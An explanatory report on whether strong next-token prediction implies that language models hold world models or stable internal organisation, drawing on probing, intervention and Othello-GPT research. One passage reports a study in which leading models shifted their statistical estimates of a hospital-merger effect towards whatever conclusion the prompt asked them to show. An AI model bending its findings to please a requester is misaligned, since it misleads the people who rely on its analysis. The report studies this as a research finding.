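# Does excellence at next-token prediction imply that large language models have stable world models or organisational integrity?

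## What do next-token prediction, world model and organisational integrity mean?

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how a text will continue. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which developers set by running the network on an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its estimates. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They hold conversations, write software and solve hard mathematical problems, and their success has contributed to a dispute about what the models contain. Some researchers infer that a network which predicts text so well must have built an internal model of the things the text describes. Others think that a vast store of memorised passages and rules of thumb could produce the same predictions. This dispute is often confused with the separate question of whether a model's internal organisation, whatever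 it is, survives when someone interrupts the model, changes the text around a question or trains it further.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a token corresponds to roughly four characters. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "To be or not to", for example, it might give "be" the highest probability (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

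Training needs a score for the estimates, and the standard one is prediction loss, also known as cross-entropy. It is the average surprise of the tokens that really came next, where the surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens that actually came next in a passage. Their surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and the loss is the average, 0.77 nats per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over about 2.15 candidates at every step would have the same loss.

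A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible for real text. If a writer's next word is equally likely to be either of two options, the best possible estimate is 0.5 for each, and the average surprise is ln 2, or about 0.69. An excellent predictor is therefore one whose loss is close to the lowest possible for the text.

The loss depends only on the probability the network gave the true token, not on how it arrived at that probability. During training, the network always gets the true text as input for its next estimate, even after a bad guess, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*. When it generates text, however, it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes.

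### Weights, activations and context

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer includes a mechanism called attention, which brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". Each layer adds its result to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final state of that vector.

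This design can store information in the weights, the activations and the context. The weights are the adjustable numbers that training sets. They stay the same across all users and conversations until someone trains the model again. If a model can name the capital of Peru without a hint in the prompt, its weights must hold that fact. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, including the residual stream. The context is the text the model reads, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of a conversation and the model's own previous output. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) makes a similar distinction between parametric memory, which training fills, and the dynamic memory of the context window. That window has grown from a few thousand tokens in early models to more than a million.

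A model's activations do not serve as memory between calls. Services may keep copies of them to save computing time, but the weights and the text are enough to regenerate them. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore write the model as a function from a prompt to an answer, f(p) → a. A chatbot seems to remember the previous question because software puts the earlier exchange back into the prompt.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary agent as one that resets after each task, and contrasts it with newer systems that keep lasting records outside the model, such as task lists, permissions and open commitments. If one of these newer agents picks up last week's work where it left off, the continuity may come from those records rather than from the model.

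### What post-training adds

Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually in several steps. They fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset of sample conversations, then adjust it towards answers that people, or other models standing in for people, rate more highly. For mathematics and code, they often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and returns a reward of, say, +1 or −1.

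Next-token prediction alone therefore cannot account for a current assistant's abilities. Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes inside the network. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argue that post-training mostly refines a character the base model could already simulate. They cite evidence that tools built on the base model to split activations into interpretable features typically still work after post-training. This suggests that the post-trained model reuses much of the structure learned through prediction, but it does not show that a given skill, such as producing a correct proof, would have appeared without the later rewards.

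Millière and Buckner warn against the opposite error, which they call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot reason. This inference leaves out post-training, and it mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of what the system does. Base models, and small networks trained only on prediction, are the right systems for studying what prediction alone can produce.

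### Four senses of "world model"

The idea of a world model predates large language models. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting. Authors still disagree about what the term covers. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses it to mean "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causes and yield predictions. She also describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as its example. A look-up table holds memorised answers to fixed questions, and a map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, shows where the planets will stand relative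 to each other later on. Only a gravitational simulator can help answer what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

Machine learning has a more formal definition, in which a world model consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every standard language model fits this definition. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the rule is to append the token to the text. The "world" in this construction is the text itself, so the result leaves open whether the network represents what the text is about.

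Four senses of "world model" are useful for that question, and a simple example helps distinguish them. The example is a hypothetical network trained only on lists of turns taken by taxis in a city. The hidden state is the street corner the taxi has reached.

In the **decodable** sense, a network has a world model if the corner where a route ends can be read out of its activations. To test this, researchers record the activations for many routes whose end points they know, train a small model called a probe to compute the corner from them, and test it on new routes. The probe has to be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one might work out the corner by itself and reveal little about the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds two checks against trivial results. An equally simple probe should fail on the raw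 input, since otherwise the network has contributed nothing. It should also fail on the output, since otherwise the task itself forces the network to hold the information.

Information can be present in the activations without affecting the output, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. To test this, researchers intervene by changing the activations to encode a different corner, then check whether the network predicts the turns available there. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activation of a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the experimenters held it at zero, the network produced negative continuations, and when they held it at one, positive ones. The neuron influenced the next character but did not determine it. Such experiments can be harder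 in a transformer, because several layers may read from and write to the residual stream, and an effective edit may have to change activations at more than one layer. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts a language model as having a world model if it passes both the probe and the intervention.

A network's street map is **coherent** if it treats routes to the same corner alike from there on and distinguishes routes to different corners. For example, going north then east may lead to the same corner as going east then north. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures the first property as compression and the second as distinction. It compares long continuations because two corners may allow the same next turn and differ only several blocks later. A language model gives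 every token some probability, so the paper counts a continuation as possible only if each step has a probability above a chosen threshold.

**Transferable.** If a network has organised what it learned around street corners, it should learn new facts about corners quickly. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by fine-tuning a model on many small artificial tasks. In the taxi case, the experimenters would give each corner a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on the labels of a few routes. They would then check whether the network gives unseen routes to the same corner the same label, and whether it typically gives routes to different corners different labels in some of the tasks. A few examples always fit several rules. The rule a learner tends to adopt is its inductive bias, and the test measures whether that bias follows the states of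 the world.

Each sense is more demanding than the one before it, though a network can pass a later test without passing an earlier one. Probes and interventions examine a network's internals, while comparing routes examines only its behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that a look-up table of move sequences could perfectly predict every board position in tic-tac-toe. The table would also treat different routes to the same position alike, yet few people would say it contains a model of the game.

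### Organisational integrity

The phrase "organisational integrity" is not an established technical term in research on language models. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses it to mean the capacity of institutions to audit and override AI systems. The same paper's term "temporal integrity" is closer to the sense in this report's question. It concerns whether a system stays safe over long interactions, updates and shifts in its inputs. Natangelo (2025) proposes a Narrative Continuity Test for whether a model remains the same interlocutor over time. *Neither Layer Alone* (2026) defines an "agent epistemic integrity" that a system can lack even when each of its outputs looks correct, for example if it acts on stale information as if it were reliable.

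Organisational integrity here means how well a system's internal states, commitments and ways of computing persist or recover when something disturbs them.

- **Interruption.** Someone stops the system in the middle of a task, or disturbs its activations in the middle of a computation, and then lets it continue. The question is whether it returns to the same state and the same plan. After a restart, a language model can recompute its activations from the full text. If software has cut or summarised the text, whatever stood only in the missing part is gone.
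- **Context change.** The text around a question changes in a way that should not affect the answer: another wording, another language, an irrelevant remark, a long stretch of unrelated material. The restriction to irrelevant changes is essential, because a good system should change its answer when it gets new evidence.
- **Weight change.** Someone fine-tunes the model on a narrow task and measures what has happened to its other abilities, its dispositions and its internal representations.

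A system may pass one of these tests and fail another. Rewording a question leaves the weights alone, for example, while fine-tuning rewrites them.

Integrity also differs from accuracy. We measure accuracy by comparing a system's answer with the truth, and integrity by comparing the answer with what the same system does under other conditions. A system can therefore be consistently wrong, or answer correctly under some conditions but not others.

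Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, found the unstable kind of success when they changed the context of a task. They generated artificial price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger, so they knew that the true effect was to make prices about 4.17 per cent higher on average across all departments by the end of the period. Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data with statistical code. In a neutral prompt, Allen and Peterson asked the models to determine the effect. In a second, they asked them to show that hospitals raise prices after a merger, and in a third, to show that they do not. The models closest to the true effect under the neutral prompt were often the ones whose estimates shrank most under the third. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among them.

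Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful analyst may change the presentation but not the estimate, in reply to the objection that a request to "show" something is an instruction and a helpful assistant follows instructions. They compare the case to a calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 because the user said they needed that result. Their stability score divides each department's shift by that department's neutral estimate. Three of the six departments had no true effect, so an accurate model's neutral estimates for them are near zero, and a trivial shift can produce a huge ratio. This makes the strength of the trade-off between accuracy and stability uncertain, but the leading models' raw estimates of the overall effect, which do not depend on the ratio, also fell sharply.

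A model's errors can also be stable under rewording without being coherent. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made the same mistakes regardless of the phrasing or language of the prompt. But substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often produced inconsistent results.

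## Must a perfect predictor of text contain a model of what produces the text?

The best-known argument that a perfect predictor must model what produces the text comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He argues that text is a trace of whatever produced it, such as a person's beliefs, a chain of reasoning or a physical event, so a system has to capture that source to predict the text really well. The mathematician Geordie Williamson made a similar case in a public lecture in July 2026. His lecture notes, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026), use the example of a geometry textbook page with one token missing from a proof. A mathematician who reads only the surrounding paragraph can tell that the token names a point, but not which one. A reader who knows some geometry and has seen the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Williamson concludes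 that a system very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

Memorised text alone could not produce such predictions. Williamson points out that even short, reasonable phrases may never have appeared before. For example, when the notes were written, a Google search found no instance of "tickled an echidna" on the internet. A good predictor therefore has to generalise, but it might do so through rules of thumb that have little to do with geometry.

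The argument has four steps:

- The next token often depends on facts that the preceding text does not state outright.
- A predictor that ignores such a fact gives worse probabilities, and so has a higher loss.
- A predictor with a very low loss must therefore take account of these facts.
- To take account of them, it must contain a model of what produced the text.

Few people would dispute that hidden facts affect the next token. It is less clear how low "very low" has to be, and whether taking account of those facts requires modelling their source.

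One idealised predictor does, almost literally, contain a model of what produces the text. Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by averaging the predictions of every program that could have generated it so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out the guarantee for any source whose probabilities a program can compute. The method's total excess loss, compared with a predictor that knew the source from the start, stays below a fixed limit however long the sequence becomes, so the average excess per token shrinks to zero. The method succeeds because its collection of programs includes the true source. But no computer can carry it out exactly, and the guarantee does not apply to a trained network, because the network does not search through all programs.

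### Exact prediction recovers the rules

Vafa and colleagues, who devised the compression and distinction tests, also give a provable version of the argument. It applies to worlds that behave as deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of tokens, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and token. Illegal moves lead to a special state called reject, which the automaton can never leave. In the taxi example, the states are street corners, the tokens are turns, and a turn where there is no street leads to reject. A sequence is valid if it never reaches reject, and the automaton's language is the set of all valid sequences.

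A model makes *exact next-token predictions* if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to all the tokens the automaton allows and only those. It *recovers* the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it can generate all the valid continuations, of any length, and no invalid ones. Vafa and colleagues prove that these two properties are equivalent. A continuation is valid when each of its tokens is valid at the point where it comes, so a model that is right about every token is right about every continuation. The converse holds because a single token is a continuation of length one.

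An exact predictor is therefore coherent in the sense defined earlier, because it allows the same continuations after any two routes to the same corner. This supports answering yes when prediction is perfect. But the proof concerns only behaviour, so it would hold equally for a transformer or an infinitely long look-up table. It also requires correct predictions after every valid sequence, including those that never occur in training, and no finite set of tests can establish this for an unlimited set of sequences.

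### Nearly exact prediction can miss the rules entirely

A model's next-token predictions can be nearly always valid without the model having nearly recovered the automaton. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column still has room.

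A model that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet every move it proposes is legal until a column fills up. In a grid with n rows, a column can hold any number of discs from 0 to n, so the share of states with no full column is (n/(n + 1))⁷. This share is 34 per cent for an ordinary grid with six rows and 99.3 per cent for a grid with 1,000 rows, although the model is the same in both cases.

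The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, explains why next-token tests can be misleading. In an automaton with no redundant states, for any two different states, some sequence of tokens is valid from one but not the other. But the shortest such sequence may be long. For example, in a game where each move drops a disc into a column of a 1,000-row grid, any sequence of 999 moves is legal both from an empty grid and from one with a single disc in the first column. A sequence of 1,000 moves in the first column is legal only from the empty grid, because the other has room there for just 999 more discs. A test that checks only the next token therefore cannot show whether a model treats these two boards differently.

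In this game, prediction loss is barely more informative than a count of legal moves, although it is more sensitive because it depends on the size of each probability. Suppose the players choose at random among the columns with room. While every column has room, 1/7 for each is the best possible estimate, and the loss is ln 7, or about 1.946 nats. Once one column is full, a model that tracks the board gives 1/6 to each of the others, while the model that ignores the board still gives 1/7 and has an extra loss of ln(7/6), or about 0.154 nats. Averaged over all the states of the 1,000-row grid in which a move is possible, the extra loss is about 0.001 nats.

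### How much the loss rewards a distinction

Natural text has no list of legal moves, and almost any word can follow any other with some small probability. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a result that suits this case better. It starts with a finite set of possible states of the world, each with its own probabilities for the next token in each context. A model may distinguish two states or merge them, which means it assigns the same next-token probabilities to both. The result concerns how much merging states worsens the model's predictions.

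With the best possible predictions for a given way of merging states, the loss is:

L = H(Y | C, W) + E_C [ Σₓ πₓ JSₓ(C) ]

The first term is the average surprise of the next token Y for someone who knows both the context C and the true state W, and no predictor can avoid it. The second term is the excess loss. It adds up the Jensen-Shannon divergence JSₓ of each group x of merged states, weighted by the group's probability πₓ, and averages over the contexts in the training data. JSₓ measures how much the merged states' predictions differ. It is the average extra loss, in nats, from predicting with a mixture of those states' next-token probabilities instead of the probabilities for the true state.

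When a model treats a group of states as one, its loss rises if those states give different next-token probabilities in the training data and stays the same if they don't. A predictor with the lowest possible loss must therefore take account of every hidden fact that changes the next-token probabilities in the contexts it was trained on. This proves a limited form of the claim that a perfect predictor must contain a model of what produces the text.

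The conclusion is much weaker when the loss is only close to the minimum, because a model can merge distinct states with little effect on its average loss. Suppose two states are equally likely, and that in a certain context the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other. Otherwise it is "no". A model that keeps the states apart can achieve a loss of 0.325 nats in this context. A model that merges them does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Merging the states therefore raises the loss by about 0.368 nats, more than doubling it. But if the distinction matters for only one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by only about 0.00004 nats per token. A model with an average loss 0.01 nats above the minimum could have merged about 270 such pairs, each affecting different tokens, and we could not tell which from the overall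 loss.

Low loss still limits how much a model can ignore. Williamson recounts that the loss of language models falls predictably towards the entropy of the text as developers add parameters and training data. Each fall leaves less room for a model to treat different contexts as the same when doing so worsens its predictions, so there is good reason to expect better predictors to make more distinctions. But how much a distinction lowers the loss may be very different from how much it matters to a user. Dalla Riva suggests that whether a proof is valid, whether code is correct and whether a long text is consistent may all have only weak effects on individual next tokens. Post-training can reward these properties directly, so a model may learn to respect them even if training on prediction did little to teach them.

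A preference for simple representations would make rare distinctions still more vulnerable. Dalla Riva models this by adding a penalty, β, for each nat of information that the model keeps about the state. Keeping a distinction is then worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by more than β times its information content. In the example, telling two equally likely states apart takes ln 2 nats. The distinction would be worth keeping for any β below about 0.53 if it mattered at every token, but only for β below about 0.00005 if it mattered at one token in 10,000. The paper does not show that real training applies such a penalty.

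A network's actual predictions also fall short of the best possible ones. The theorem describes what the loss rewards but does not prove that training will find it. Chedid splits excess loss into information that the network's representation has lost and errors in how its final stage uses the information that remains. A model may therefore make a poor prediction even though its activations hold the relevant fact. To reach the minimum loss, it must both keep the relevant information and use it correctly.

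### Distinctions the training data do not make

If two states give the same next-token probabilities in every training context, a model can merge them without increasing its loss. This can happen even when language could easily express the difference, because nobody wrote about it in the training data. Dalla Riva proves that the simplest encoding with no excess loss keeps exactly the distinctions that change next-token probabilities in some training context. A more detailed encoding could have the same loss, so minimising the loss neither requires the extra detail nor rules it out.

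An experiment with very small transformers illustrates the effect. Dalla Riva trained them on code in Lisp, a language that uses many brackets, and varied how much of the training code kept its brackets. The test measured how much higher a model's loss was on new code with shuffled brackets than on the same code with balanced brackets. With all brackets removed from training, the difference was effectively zero (−0.002), as expected for a model that had never seen brackets. With brackets in a tenth of the training code it was 0.46, and with brackets throughout it was 0.78. A small amount of exposure therefore produced most of the effect, although nobody labelled any code as balanced or unbalanced. Training on prediction can teach a structural distinction without such labels if the text contains evidence of it.

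The same limit applies to cause and effect. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that a model trained to predict observed events can learn which events go together without learning what would happen if someone acted differently. For instance, suppose a model is trained on a record of barometer readings and weather in which nobody ever moved the needle by hand. The model could predict every entry perfectly and still be wrong about whether moving the needle brings rain. Text written by people often describes interventions and explains causes, so language models have better evidence than this record provides. How much they can learn about causes from that evidence will vary by subject.

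### What the text leaves undetermined

Some facts affect the next token but cannot be worked out from the text so far. Dalla Riva's formula compares the model with someone who knows the true state, and a model that reads only text may be unable to predict as well. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, calls this shortfall a sufficiency gap. It remains even for a predictor with unlimited capacity that has learned the probabilities of the text exactly.

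Corielli's construction mixes a deterministic process with a random one. A simple case shows how an ideal predictor's probabilities can differ from those of the process producing the text. Suppose a hidden switch selects one of two sources with equal probability. One source always prints 1, while the other prints 0 or 1 at random, like a fair coin. After reading 1, 1, 1, an ideal predictor gives the constant source a probability of 8/9, because the random source would produce this sequence only one time in eight. It therefore gives the next 1 a probability of 17/18, or about 0.94. If the random source is running, the true probability is 0.5, so the ideal predictor is badly overconfident. Its expected loss on the next token is then 1.47 nats, against 0.69 for someone who can see the switch. Even so, no other estimate based on the text alone would do better when averaged over both sources.

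Outside information, such as a tool that reports the position of the switch, can help. Corielli shows that such a report makes the predictor rate the correct source as more likely only if the report's reliability exceeds the probability the predictor had assigned to the wrong source based on the text. Here, the tool would have to be right more than 8/9 of the time. To eliminate the gap, it would have to reveal the switch's position with certainty.

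A perfect text predictor therefore often needs a set of probabilities over the possible sources rather than a description of the true one. Such a set is a belief state, which researchers have looked for in small trained networks. The ideal predictor in the example does in a sense model what produces the text, because it represents both sources correctly and is uncertain only about which one is producing it.

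For natural language, Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a similar limit on recovering what a speaker meant. They divide the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning M, given the utterance U, into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Here C is the context the speaker and listener share. The first part is the uncertainty that remains even in context, which is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. The second is what the context reveals beyond the words. The total limits how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it has learned from.

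Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, and about a fifth of the lines omitted one. The task was to identify the intended pronoun from the activations of a model that had processed the line. The theoretical maximum accuracy was about 93 per cent. A baseline that copied the pronoun if it was present and otherwise answered "I" reached 85 per cent. None of the six models tested, which had 2 to 14 billion parameters, did much better.

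The result is limited evidence about ordinary language models because the models tested saw each line in isolation. The shared context that Cheng and Cotterell withheld includes the earlier conversation as well as the picture and sound. A chatbot usually has the earlier conversation, and a novel or a transcript may supply most of what a reader needs to identify a missing pronoun. The limit still applies to any context that isn't written down. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) predicts that models learned from text will be weaker on precise quantities and perception than on abstract relations and causes, because many different physical situations can fit the same description. This is plausible, but the size of the difference is an empirical question.

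### The same predictions from a different mechanism

Even if the text determines the state and a network predicts the text perfectly, the network might arrive at the state by a different process from the one that produced the text. An automaton computes each state from the previous one, one token at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) studies how a transformer can still reach the correct state. According to Vafa and colleagues' summary, transformers with few layers can in theory represent any finite automaton, and networks trained directly on the correct states can learn to do so.

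To track a light switch, an automaton flips between "on" and "off" with each press. A network could take a shortcut by counting all the presses at once and checking whether the total is odd. The two methods always agree, but the second never steps through the sequence of states. A more general shortcut works for any finite automaton. Each token is a rule for changing the state, and two successive rules combine into one. A network can combine neighbouring rules in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 tokens in ten rounds.

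A network that uses shortcuts may still have a world model. The network that counts presses still computes whether the light is on, and a probe might find that information in its activations. But it doesn't reproduce the step-by-step process that left the light on or off. For many purposes this will not matter, but it could if someone wants to stop the process halfway, change one step and see what follows, because the network may have no corresponding step to change.

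The loss also doesn't fully determine the activations. A transformer multiplies the final vector in its residual stream by a matrix to get a score for each token, so changes to the vector that the matrix maps to zero don't affect the output. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) observes that even an ideal predictor's activations can drift in such directions. The drift is harmless as long as the network only has to predict the next token of a given text. It may cause trouble if the network feeds its own activations back into itself to plan several steps ahead, because low loss on given text doesn't guarantee that the activations will stay accurate over those steps. The room for drift depends on the network, and there may be little or none if the matrix scores many more tokens than the vector has entries.

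The last step of the argument for yes therefore does not follow from prediction alone. A perfect predictor must distinguish the situations that its training text distinguishes, but its predictions do not reveal how it represents or computes them. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or test it on new tasks. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) looks inside the network, using simulated environments where the true state is known at every step. The model sees only an incomplete text description, and the experimenters compare its internal state with the logged facts that the next description depends on, so they can score that state separately from the wording of the prediction.

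## Do small models trained only to predict represent hidden states?

Nobody has a complete list of the states behind ordinary text, so it is hard to say what a large language model's activations should contain. Researchers have avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences whose source they control, so that they can compute the true state at every step and look for it in the network's activations.

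### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known experiments use Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, along a row, column or diagonal, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs along several lines, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but does not directly show who owns them.

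In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square that is empty at the start of the game. The training data contained no boards and no rules. The tokens began as random vectors, so the network started with no information that C4 is next to B4.

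On new games, the trained network's most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games chose illegal moves 5 per cent of the time. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network on a dataset that excluded every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent on games it could not have memorised.

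A similar result holds for chess. A network of the same design trained on chess transcripts predicts a legal move in 99.8 per cent of cases, and a linear probe can recover the board position from its activations, according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024).

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each Othello square as black, white or empty. Colour is harder to classify than emptiness, because an occupied square never becomes empty again. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so the extra layer alone does not explain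 the low error.

The linear probes had been trained on the wrong variable, the colour of the disc on each square. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. These probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for probes trained on black and white.

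The "black"/"white" and "mine"/"yours" codings hold the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. But a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, and a linear probe cannot reverse its reading from one turn to the next. A failed probe may therefore show only that the experimenter chose an unsuitable description of the state. Some of the network's attention heads, the parallel units of its attention mechanism, also fit the "mine"/"yours" coding, because they use only every second move, and therefore only one player's moves.

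### Changing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses this information by editing its activations. For example, if there was a white disc on E6, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black, then let the network finish its computation. If the network uses the information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

For each case, they took as many of the network's top moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a further 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average still fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for those boards, because no training game contained them.

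Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. They added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

An edit to a single layer may not last. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit across five layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and one explanation they suggest is that the network repairs its own computation. If so, this would be a small case of the recovery that organisational integrity involves, made possible by the original moves still being in the context.

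Whether a network uses a board that a probe can read seems to depend on the network's depth. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of different sizes. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read roughly nine in ten squares from a one-layer network, but editing the network's representation of the board did not change its moves as it should have. Such edits did work in a four-layer network. The one-layer network's board was therefore decodable, but the test found no evidence that the network used it, though an edit can also fail because the editing method is faulty.

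Hazineh and colleagues found that even in the eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were close to their most accurate there. The earlier layers had probably already used the information about the board.

### Do larger language models learn the same thing?

Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters each. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Earlier training on language gave no consistent advantage, and it often made the results worse when there was little Othello data.

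When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to about 3 to 6 per cent. If each move had an independent error rate below 0.1 per cent, fewer than 0.2 per cent of pairs would contain an illegal move. A nearly perfect score on the next move was therefore a poor predictor of accuracy even on the move after it.

Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and found cosine similarities of roughly 0.7 to 0.97 between the mapped vectors, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. This seems to be weaker evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, because two models could have similar activations without either encoding the board, though Yuan and Søgaard regard it as stronger. The comparison also used versions trained on just 20,000 games, which chose illegal moves in roughly 15 to 38 per cent of cases.

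### How Othello-GPT works out the board

Othello-GPT cannot update the board after each move, as a person following a game would, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. A reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim research report from 2024, explains the difficulty. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them beforehand. But each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, including at earlier moves, so the board at the previous move is completed too late to be used for the current one.

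The report suggests that the network probably combines many local rules instead. For example, when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the network's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is reasonable because a disc at the edge often captures its neighbours, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move. In such cases, the network takes more layers to get the squares right. Across many games, the estimated owner of a square switches back and forth from layer to layer, as expected if the network is adding together many unreliable rules. The report's evidence does not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

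Once the network has represented the board, it still has to find the legal moves. A move to G1 is legal, for example, if the opponent has a disc on F1 and the player has one on E1. The report counts 1,036 patterns of this kind in the game. In three of the later layers, it found neurons that respond almost exclusively to small groups of these patterns. Together, these neurons cover 75 per cent of the patterns, or 91 per cent under a looser criterion. The word "heuristics" is a little misleading for this stage, because Othello's rule for legal moves amounts to a list of patterns, and a network that detected all of them would apply the rule exactly.

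Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In one later layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but accuracy dropped sharply when they fixed the neurons at their average values instead.

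They also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares outside the central sixteen, the move's probability fell to less than 1 per cent of its former value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.8 per cent of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to predict the same move.

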